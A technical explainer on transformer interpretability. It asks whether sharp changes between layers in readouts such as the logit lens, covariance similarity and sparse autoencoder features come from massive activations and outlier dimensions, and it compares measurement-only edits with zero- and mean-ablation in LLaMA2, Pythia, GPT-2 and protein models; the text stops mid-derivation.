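# Testing apparent layer boundaries in transformers by intervening on massive activations and outlier dimensions

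## Large activations, layer-by-layer readings and the ways to edit them

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. A token's list at a given depth is its hidden state. To study what happens inside the model, researchers record the hidden states after every layer and measure them. The measurements often change slowly over many layers and then jump between one layer and the next, which can look like the point where one kind of processing ends and another begins.

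An apparent layer boundary could instead come from a handful of numbers in the hidden state that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. These numbers appear at one layer, disappear at another, and strongly affect many measurements. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter can remove the large numbers from either the recorded data or the running model and measure again.

### The residual stream

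Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it, so that for a whole layer

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for the two blocks together. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the entire model in these terms. Since everything works by addition, a number that enters the stream at layer 2 is still there at layer 30 unless some block in between adds its negative.

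Modern models normalise the hidden state before each block. The Llama family and many others use RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}\; g_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g_i$ is a learned gain for coordinate $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only the block receives the normalised copy; the stream keeps its original values. All coordinates of a token share one divisor, so a single very large coordinate shrinks the others. For example, if a token has 4,096 coordinates and two of them are 2,622 and 1,547 (sizes that do occur, as described below), those two alone put the root mean square at about 48. Before the gains, an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 then becomes 0.004, while the large ones become roughly 55 and 33, so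 the block effectively receives a vector with two entries.

### Readouts and apparent boundaries

A readout is any measurement taken on hidden states. Four kinds matter here.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state to get a next-token prediction from that depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that this method relies on the assumption that the remaining layers contribute nothing. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption by first passing the state through a small linear map trained separately for each layer.

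A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden state at a given layer. Its accuracy indicates how well a linear rule can recover that property from that layer.

Similarity scores compare hidden states. Cosine similarity compares two vectors, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by scoring, from 0 to 1, how similarly they arrange the same inputs.

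Entropy measures how evenly hidden states spread across the available directions. It is low when a few directions hold most of the variation. In many models, it falls in the middle layers and recovers later, a pattern called the compression valley.

An apparent boundary is a sharp change between neighbouring layers in any of these readouts. Much of the literature on stages of processing starts from such changes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) takes the term "stages of inference" from Lad and colleagues and introduces the stages through layer behaviours that "change sharply in depth". It follows two of its stages with linear probes and the logit lens. Lad and colleagues distinguished four phases, in which the model assembles words from tokens, builds features, gathers candidate predictions and then sharpens the final one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues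 later described three: mixing, compression and refinement. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks that predict entries in tables. It takes blocks of highly similar layers as a sign of stages, but cautions that stages can overlap.

Layers can look alike within a block and different across its edge even if the model's processing doesn't change there. A readout computes similarity from many numbers but may give most of its weight to very few of them, in which case the edge marks the layer where those few numbers changed. This would be a readout artifact, a feature that comes from how the measurement weighs the data and would appear even if the model continued the same kind of computation. A claim that the edge separates two stages of processing therefore also requires some evidence that the rest of the hidden state changes and that the model relies on the change.

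### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) systematically described the most extreme of these numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and named them massive activations. They use "activation" to mean a single value at one token and one coordinate. An activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. They call this definition loose, and it works because massive activations are so much larger than the other values.

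The main example is LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta with 4,096 coordinates per token. Its massive activations occur at two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and at two tokens, the start token (the first token of the input) and the first full stop or newline. The largest are about 2,600 and 1,500, while the median is 0.2. In a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, at most four are massive activations. Other models show the same pattern at different locations.

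| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Two largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | start token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | start token only | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | start token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues located the massive activations by layer, averaging over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations appear all at once at the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B they appear just as suddenly at layer 4. They depend very little on the text. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 across the sequences, with a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 6 per cent of the mean. A value of median magnitude averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation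 of 0.3.

Some tokenizers can put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, which affects attempts to repeat such measurements. Most of these experiments left it out. Adding it did not move the massive activations in the two LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral-8x7B it shifted some of them onto the BOS token.

Every hidden state of LLaMA2-7B from layer 2 to layer 30 contains the same few dominant values, which can distort layer-by-layer measurements. A readout that gives larger coordinates more weight will show these layers as similar, with a break at each end of the range, regardless of the other coordinates.

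Massive activations are distinct from outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described earlier in work on storing models with 8-bit numbers. Outlier features are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied that definition to the LLaMA2 models, counting a coordinate if, in over 90 of 100 test sequences, its magnitude exceeded 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a coordinate with massive activations. In a table of a hidden state with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, an outlier feature is a column with many large values, and a massive activation is a single cell. The broader term outlier dimension covers any coordinate that is unusually large or variable across many tokens. For example, in the large masked autoencoder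 (MAE ViT-L), an image network, coordinate 927 is large at every token, and there are no massive activations.

Removing massive activations requires a different intervention from removing outlier dimensions. In a model like LLaMA2-13B, leaving out the start token removes every massive activation but leaves outlier dimensions untouched. Deleting a whole coordinate removes its value at every token, large or small. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, uses "massive-activation dimensions" to mean entire coordinates. These coordinates substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages in Google's Gemma-3-4B and 12B, but had the opposite effect in the 1B model.

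### How one layer writes the large value

The large values come from a feed-forward block. In most of the models discussed here, this block has the form

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where the three $W$ are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and presses negative ones towards zero. Since the block multiplies two quantities that both grow with $x$, its output can grow with the square of the input. A moderately large input in the right direction is enough for an enormous output.

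Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, traced the process in LLaMA2-7B. They approximated each block by a matrix and computed its singular vectors, which give the input direction that the matrix stretches most and the output direction it maps that input to. In the feed-forward block of layer 2, only one input direction made the length (norm) of a token's vector explode. The first word in a text, whatever it is, enters this block with a component of around 1.5 along that direction, and its average norm rises from 3.49 before the block to 932.25 after it. The same word in second place has a much smaller component and, with few exceptions, its norm does not explode.

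The first position is special because a token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Wang and colleagues put each token in the model's vocabulary in first position, and almost every one came out of layer 2 with a high norm. Full stops and newlines acquire high norms through a different mechanism, which still operates after one removes the model's attention blocks.

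Ordinary later tokens have an average norm of 46.88 after layer 2. The start token's squared norm is roughly 400 times that of a typical later token, so it contributes about as much as 400 such tokens to a readout that sums squares over tokens.

Once the large vector exists, it hardly turns. Wang and colleagues collected every hidden state with a norm above 500, from all layers and from 1,000 rows of the WikiText2 dataset, and found an average angle of 3.1 degrees between any two. Their explanation has three parts:

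- At layer 2, the output lands along the direction that this layer's weights stretch most, which lies about 6 degrees from the observed direction. The text has little influence on it.
- Layers 3 to 30 add only small perturbations, and the residual stream carries the vector forward.
- Layer 31 has a negative eigenvalue for nearly the same direction. For an incoming vector $x$ it adds approximately $-x$, and the large values vanish.

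In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at layer 7, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. This layer was the same for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens and for tasks from arithmetic to open-ended text. The direction of the first token's hidden state also remained almost unchanged across inputs. They also attribute a role to the normalisation before the feed-forward block, whose gains are large only on the coordinates where the first token is concentrated. When they removed this normalisation, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed that layer's feed-forward block, large values still arose in the intermediate layers but shrank deeper in the network. Across ten models, the emergence layer ranged from layer 2 (in Mistral-7B, for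 example) to layer 7 (in Qwen3-8B).

Massive activations sometimes appear or disappear over more than one layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, counted attention and feed-forward blocks separately and found that one or two early blocks introduce the values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5 introduce them, and in Qwen2.5-14B, four blocks remove them at the end. Shi and colleagues likewise saw the norm keep climbing after the emergence layer in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. An apparent boundary caused by massive activations may therefore spread over a few layers, so a gradual boundary does not rule them out as the cause.

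Researchers still disagree on what exactly triggers massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU as if it passed its input through unchanged, which turns each output coordinate into a quadratic form with one dominant direction. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this assumption on six models and found it approximately true in only one. They trace massive activations to one coordinate of the normalised input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.807 for the first token while all the others were below 2. When they fed the block random numbers, the output showed massive activations if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. The dispute matters little for interpreting boundaries, because on either account the weights of an early feed-forward block fix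 the direction of the output, which produces a near-constant vector.

That vector also shapes attention. An attention sink is a token, usually the start token, that receives much of the attention regardless of the input's content. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry massive activations. After normalisation these tokens are nearly the same sparse vector, so the keys that the attention block computes from them (the vectors that other tokens match against) barely vary. Their matching scores are slightly positive while most others are negative, so the softmax function, which turns scores into shares, gives them most of the attention. The sink tokens then add almost the same vector to every later position, much as a constant bias term would. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together in trained models,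 but when Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalisation, the sinks remained. In an ordinary trained model, though, removing the large values is likely to disturb the sinks too.

### Editing the recording and editing the model

Let $h_{t,k}$ be the value at token $t$ and coordinate $k$ after some layer, $H$ the table of all these values, $M$ the set of positions to edit, and $R$ a readout.

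A measurement-only edit leaves the model alone. The experimenter runs it as usual, records $H$, and computes $R(\tilde H)$ instead of $R(H)$, where

$$\tilde h_{t,k} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (t,k)\in M,\\ h_{t,k} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Many studies drop entire tokens or coordinates instead. For example, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) discards the first few tokens of each document, and any others whose norms greatly exceed the document's median, before measuring any layer. This kind of edit can show that a boundary depended on the large values, but not whether the model uses them, because the edit doesn't change the model's computation.

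A forward edit changes values while the model runs, and all later layers receive the result. Ferrando and colleagues write such interventions with the "do" operator from causal inference. In this notation, $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h=\tilde h))$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the experimenter sets $h$ to $\tilde h$. The variants of this edit differ only in the choice of $\tilde h$.

Zero-ablation sets

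$$h_{t,k} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for } (t,k)\in M.$$

Mean-ablation sets

$$h_{t,k} \leftarrow \mu_{t,k}, \qquad \mu_{t,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h^{(n)}_{t,k},$$

where $n$ runs over $N$ texts in a reference dataset. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

Clamping holds a value at a fixed level $c$ or inside a range from $a$ to $b$:

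$$h_{t,k} \leftarrow c \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_{t,k} \leftarrow \min(\max(h_{t,k},a),b).$$

With a suitable $c$, the first form reproduces zero-ablation or mean-ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines mean-ablation as an intervention that "clamps" activations to their means. The second form alters only values outside the range. A range from −100 to 100 would reduce massive activations to a magnitude of 100 and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

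*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes a separate mean for each token position, which is essential for massive activations. Suppose coordinate 1415 holds 2,557 at the start token of a 4,096-token text and almost nothing elsewhere. Its mean over all positions is then about 0.6, so replacing the start token's value with that mean would in effect be a zero-ablation.

The location of the edit also matters. Sun, Chen and colleagues intervened once, at the layer where the values first appear, and relied on the residual stream to carry the change forward. According to Wang and colleagues, layer 31 does not then add its large negative vector and create a new outlier, because its output in this direction depends on a large input.

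Zero-ablation and mean-ablation test different things. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero can push a model away from its normal states, and massive activations are close to the worst case. Zero lies 18 standard deviations from the usual value of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, and more than 87 in LLaMA2-13B. Zeroing also shrinks the divisor in RMSNorm, so all the token's other coordinates are greatly enlarged when they reach the next block. Mean-ablation instead uses a value typical of normal operation, which keeps the size of the activation and removes only its variation from text to text. This makes it less surprising that zeroing four values ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions while replacing them with their means changed almost nothing. The model depends on a large constant in that place and makes almost no use of how it varies.

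An apparent boundary near layer 2 or layer 31 of such a model therefore raises two separate questions, whether the boundary disappears when the large values are removed and whether the model needs those values. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) argues for function in what it calls the "artifact-versus-function debate", because small models rebuilt their massive activations even inside a separate channel reserved for the answer. But showing that a model needs these values does not settle whether a stage begins at the boundary. A constant that the model needs can still produce a visible line in a similarity plot at a depth where the processing of all other tokens continues unchanged.

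## Removing outliers from the measurement alone: Pythia, GPT-2 and protein models

Removing outliers from the measurement alone is the easiest test of an apparent boundary to run, but the hard part is choosing what to remove. Large values can occur in one coordinate, at one token or at several tokens. If the edit misses them, a boundary that remains may still be an artifact.

### Two coordinates in Pythia 12B

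The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of language models for studies of this kind. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares the covariance matrices of the layers in the largest of these models, Pythia 12B. Each matrix has one row and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how far coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together across tokens, and the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate.

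To compare two matrices $A$ and $B$, they used the Frobenius cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},\qquad \langle A,B\rangle_F=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij},\qquad \|A\|_F=\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle_F}.$$

This is the ordinary cosine between the two matrices, each written out as one long vector. For covariance matrices it lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the norms cancels differences in overall scale, which matter here because hidden states have different norms at different depths.

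The division does not correct for a single oversized coordinate. If a coordinate's values are 100 times as large as the others, its variance is 10,000 times as large, and since the score multiplies variances, the coordinate counts 100 million times as much as an ordinary one. Suppose a layer has 5,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and at the next layer two of them jump to a variance of 10,000 while the other 4,998 don't change. The score between the two layers is then 0.025. The score between two later layers that both have these two large coordinates would stay above 0.999 even if half of the remaining coordinates dropped to zero and the other half doubled in variance.

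In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance, and the similarity map breaks there. When Belrose and colleagues removed these two dimensions, the break disappeared and similarity declined smoothly as the number of layers between two states grew. (Elsewhere they give "Layer 5 and later" as the layers with the outlier dimensions. This is consistent if it refers to hidden states, because they write the state after layer 4 as $h_5$.)

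Removing two coordinates deletes two rows and two columns from a covariance matrix with thousands of each. By this measure, almost all of the hidden state changes gradually through the depth where the full matrix shows a jump, so the break at layer 4 is a readout artifact. The gradual change is weaker evidence against a stage of processing, because a covariance matrix summarises only how pairs of coordinates vary together, and a model could change what it computes without changing the matrix much. Other sharp changes need not be readout artifacts. Belrose and colleagues note that the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it.

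Deleting a coordinate removes its values at every token, so the result doesn't show whether the two coordinates in Pythia 12B varied widely across all tokens or had enormous values at only a few.

### How outlier dimensions distort the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues examined the covariances because they wanted to know why the logit lens is unreliable. In their notation the lens is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

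where LayerNorm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the output matrix. If the updates of the skipped layers are far from zero on average, the lens leaves out a constant that the output matrix may depend on.

Outlier dimensions make this worse. Belrose and colleagues call them "rogue dimensions", a term from Timkey and van Schijndel, and point out that they are spread unevenly over the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues had earlier found that removing an outlier direction can drastically harm a model's performance. The logit lens may have the same problem even when nothing is removed. If the output matrix relies on an outlier dimension being present, or being absent, then a state from a layer where the opposite holds will give poor predictions, however much information about the next word it contains. The lens's predictions would then improve suddenly at the depth where the outlier dimensions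 change.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, another EleutherAI model, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a passage of scientific prose. Taken at face value, this would place the start of prediction at layer 21. The tuned lens produced sensible predictions from earlier layers of the same model. Its map for layer $\ell$ consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$,

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell),$$

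which Belrose and colleagues trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Since the model itself stays fixed, this too is a change to the measurement alone. The late start at layer 21 was therefore a property of the logit lens. How much of it came from outlier dimensions is unclear, because $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ correct for the missing constant, the outliers and the gradual drift all at once.

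In a further experiment on Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied the lens $(A_\ell,b_\ell)$ trained for one layer to the states of another. The loss rose only modestly between nearby layers, and it rose more between layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). A lens trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions also did worse on a layer without them than a lens transferred in the other direction. Their discussion of probes includes a plausible reason, which is that a direction that is always large can act as a constant for the probe even if it carries no information about the input. A lens that relies on such a constant would fail where the constant is missing. Applying one readout across all depths can therefore produce an apparent boundary, which training a separate readout for each layer avoids.

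### One token in GPT-2, several in Pythia-160M

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes the same problem in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each feature stands for something meaningful. Delisle and Tan focus on the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded states vary most.

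In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers (numbered here from 0), they measured this direction's share of the total variance after each layer. The share is 5% in the embeddings, 10% after layer 0, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 87% through layer 8, falls to 45% after layer 10, and is 6% after the final normalisation. In three copies with random weights, it stays near 4 or 5% throughout. Training therefore creates a steep rise around layers 2 and 3, which will appear in any measure that weights directions by their variance. Cosine similarity, CKA and the entropy used to detect the compression valley are susceptible to this effect.

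To find out which tokens were responsible, Delisle and Tan recomputed the principal component without some of them. They used up to 128 short passages from Wikipedia articles and a layer near the middle of each model.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.59% | 2.85% |
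| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.52% | 66.73% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.79% | 8.69% |

Removing one token per passage eliminates nearly all of the dominance in GPT-2 but has almost no effect in Pythia-160M. If a break near layer 3 remains after the first token is dropped from Pythia-160M, this shows only that the token was not the sole cause. Removing a coordinate, which worked in Pythia 12B, or removing the principal component itself would be a better choice.

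Llama-3.1-8B switches groups depending on whether the tokenizer adds a BOS token. When the token is present, it accounts for the dominant variance, and leaving it out is enough. Without it, other tokens account for that variance, and the first position explains little. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the first slot of the stored array barely lowered the share, but leaving out all special tokens as well brought it down to 14.87%. Padding in front of shorter texts would explain this, because it moves the start token out of the first slot.

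Other figures from Delisle and Tan suggest that the artifact in Pythia does not belong to a coordinate that is large at every token, unlike some artifacts, such as the one in coordinate 927 of the image network MAE ViT-L. In Pythia-1.4B they counted 2.87% of tokens as having a large norm. Passages in these data average fewer than 80 tokens, so first positions make up only about 1.3% of tokens, and more than half of the large-norm tokens must be at later positions.

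Text length gives a second clue to whether the variance comes from a few large tokens. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all tokens has the value $M$ along some direction and the rest are near zero. The variance along that direction is $f(1-f)M^2$, which for small $f$ shrinks as $f$ shrinks. If only a fixed number of tokens per text are large, longer texts will dilute them, whereas a coordinate that is large everywhere would keep its share of the variance. In a separate test on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the component's share was 87.61% with 128-token texts, 66.63% with 512 tokens and 33.03% with 2,049. With the first position excluded, it still fell from 80.04% at 128 tokens to 54.99% at 512. The remaining variance therefore behaves as if it came from a few large tokens per text, all pointing in about the same direction. The height of an apparent boundary also depends on the text length the experimenter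 chooses.

When the large tokens have no fixed position, an experimenter can select them by norm. Delisle and Tan did this for Qwen3-8B. They dropped every token whose norm exceeded five times the median, which was 0.80% of tokens, and the component's share at layer 7 fell from 99.71% to 2.91%. A cutoff of 20 times the median worked equally well at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 it removed no tokens and left the share at about 75%. Using that cutoff at every layer would create a new break between layers 18 and 30, where the filter stops working.

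### Features that change from one training run to the next

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but from different random seeds, should agree at least on the features that matter most to the model. Delisle and Tan began by testing this. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstructed hidden state. They counted a feature as shared if the other run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

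At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, two seeds shared only 4% of the 50 most important features. After Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component from the recorded states and trained again, the figure was 86%. Removing more components made little difference (90% with two, 80% with ten, 84% with fifty), so the first one was responsible for the low overlap. The gain was confined to the top-ranked features. In their main experiments on this model, about half of the whole dictionary was shared with or without the component.

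The instability has a simple geometric cause. Write the component of a hidden state along the dominant direction as $a\mathbf{v}$, with $a$ positive. An autoencoder can learn $\mathbf{v}$ as one feature, or it can learn two tilted features,

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm=\cos\theta\,\mathbf{v}\pm\sin\theta\,\mathbf{u},\qquad a\mathbf{v}=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\mathbf{d}_++\mathbf{d}_-),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. The sideways parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. A second run can use a different $\mathbf{u}$ and end up with features whose cosine similarity to the first pair is only $\cos^2\theta$. The training method that Delisle and Tan used limits the number of active features per token to 64 but puts no price on their size, so it gives no reason to prefer one solution to another. Removing one feature of a pair destroys the cancellation and leaves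 a squared error of $a^2\tan^2\theta/4$ at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. Because $a$ is enormous, the damage is large and the arbitrary feature ranks as important.

In GPT-2, the problem again comes from the first position. When Delisle and Tan left that position out of the loss used for the ranking, without any retraining, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70%.

The effect varies with depth, so it can look like a layer boundary. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23. The sharing rates for the top 50 features were 14%, 8% and 96%. A researcher comparing layers 12 and 23 might conclude that the model's features become far more definite towards the end. With the component removed, the sharing rate was 92% at both layers and 68% at layer 3. Most of the contrast between layers therefore came from that one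 direction, though layer 3 still differed from the later two.

Scores for reconstruction quality suffer in a similar way. The autoencoders rebuild the dominant component almost perfectly. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, and the autoencoders explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component. For Pythia-1.4B, the formula gives a factor of about 14 at layer 12 and 1.1 at layer 23, so the reported error would jump between those layers even if the autoencoder reconstructed the rest of the hidden state equally well at both.

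### Boundary tokens in protein models

All of the edits so far made a sharp contrast shrink or vanish. In a study of protein language models, the overall pattern survived. These models read proteins as text, with amino acids as tokens. Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, ran 1,377 proteins through several sizes of the model ESM2 and through another model, Ankh. At each layer they joined the hidden states of a protein's tokens into a curve, and they compared the curves after rotating them into the best alignment. They then asked how many independent directions the differences between curves occupy, using the effective dimension

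$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component. If $n$ components have equal variance, the result is $n$. If one component dominates, it is close to 1.

The formula is very sensitive to outliers. In the GPT-2 figures above, the first component has 96.66% of the variance, so the effective dimension must be below 1.08. With the first position removed, no component exceeds 3.89% of the variance, so the effective dimension must be at least 25.

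Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen found that the effective dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, with a larger rise in larger models. In an erratum, they explain that their earlier analysis had included the beginning-of-sequence token for ESM2 and the end-of-sequence token for Ankh. These tokens have no biological meaning and tend to have much larger norms than the others. When they excluded these tokens, the effective dimension was higher, as expected, but it still rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones.

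A second analysis in the same study was hardly affected. It linked each amino acid to its nearest neighbours in the hidden states and checked the links against the protein's physical structure. These links depend only on which points are closest together, so one very distant point changes few of them.

The boundary tokens therefore distorted the curve's height but did not create its shape. This is better evidence for a real change with depth than the raw measurement, but the correction removed only boundary tokens and kept every coordinate. Outlier dimensions or large values at other tokens could still contribute to the pattern in proteins, since excluding a boundary token can leave most of an outlier effect intact, as it did in Pythia-160M.

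### Whether the model uses the removed values

None of these edits reached the model, and a component that hardly matters to a readout can matter enormously to the model.

Delisle and Tan trained probes on hidden states recorded from Qwen-2.5-7B for four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Removing the first principal component from the recorded states barely changed the probes' average accuracy, which was 86.20% with the full states and 86.27% without the component. They also removed the component from the running model at the same layer, replacing its value at every token with a single average. This raised the model's loss from 2.578 to 8.443, and so raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) from about 13 to about 4,600. Removing a random direction in the same way raised the loss only to 2.585.

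The component's share of the variance does not predict how much removing it raises the loss either. The component holds over 90% of the variance in both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, but removing it raised the loss by 0.80 in GPT-2 and by 0.22 in Pythia-160M.

Delisle and Tan then replaced the component with a separate average for each token position. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B the loss returned almost exactly to normal. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 4.437, and Pythia-160M also recovered only partly. This split matches the token-exclusion results. Averaging by position preserves a large value that always occurs at the first position, but it mixes large values with ordinary ones when they also occur at tokens whose positions vary from text to text.

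Results from editing the forward pass of Pythia models also differ somewhat on how much the early layers matter. Belrose and colleagues bypassed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Bypassing any other layer had a nearly imperceptible effect. Delisle and Tan removed only the dominant direction from the output of one early feed-forward block in the same model, at layer 4, and the loss rose from 2.969 to 3.209, an increase of about 27% in perplexity. The two teams used different texts, and an increase of that size may look negligible next to the damage from bypassing the first layer. Neither experiment edited the two coordinates that account for the break in Pythia 12B's covariance map, so how much that model relies on them is still unknown.

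## Zeroing against mean replacement: LLaMA-2 and later models

Testing whether a model relies on its massive activations requires changing them while the model runs, and the result can depend on the replacement value. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero ruins the model, but replacing them with their averages does not. Later work repeated both edits on many other models and found that neither has much effect on some of them.

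### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues ran the original experiment on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. In each model, they edited the hidden state where massive activations first appear, which is the output of layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B. They overwrote the massive activations, up to four numbers in the 7B model and two in the 13B, and let the remaining layers run as normal. They measured the damage by perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and by average zero-shot accuracy on five question sets.

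| Model | Edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

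Random guessing would average about 40% on the five question sets, because three offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four. Both models therefore perform no better than chance when the large values are set to zero.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations whose average magnitude was close to the median, and performance did not drop. This rules out that zeroing any four activations would hurt performance. The control is weak, though, because zeroing a value of 0.2 barely moves the hidden state, while zeroing the massive activations moves it by nearly 3,000. Moving the hidden state that far in a random direction would have been a harder test.

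The contrast also appears in CLIP ViT-L, an image network. Sun and colleagues replaced the two largest values at layer 13, where they first appear, with either zeros or their means. Accuracy on the ImageNet dataset dropped significantly with zeros and negligibly with means. They then tried a much larger mean replacement on networks with registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image. Replacing the whole hidden state of every register with its average after every layer changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in four DINOv2 networks.

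### A constant plus a variation

The two edits disagree because they remove different things. Write the value of a massive activation on text $n$ as

$$a_n=\mu+\delta_n,$$

where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta_n$ is the deviation on this one. Mean-ablation removes $\delta_n$ and keeps $\mu$, while zero-ablation removes both. If $\ell(a)$ is the model's loss on the text when the activation has the value $a$, the costs of the two edits are

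$$C_{\mathrm{mean}}=\ell(\mu)-\ell(\mu+\delta_n),\qquad C_{\mathrm{zero}}=\ell(0)-\ell(\mu+\delta_n),$$

and therefore

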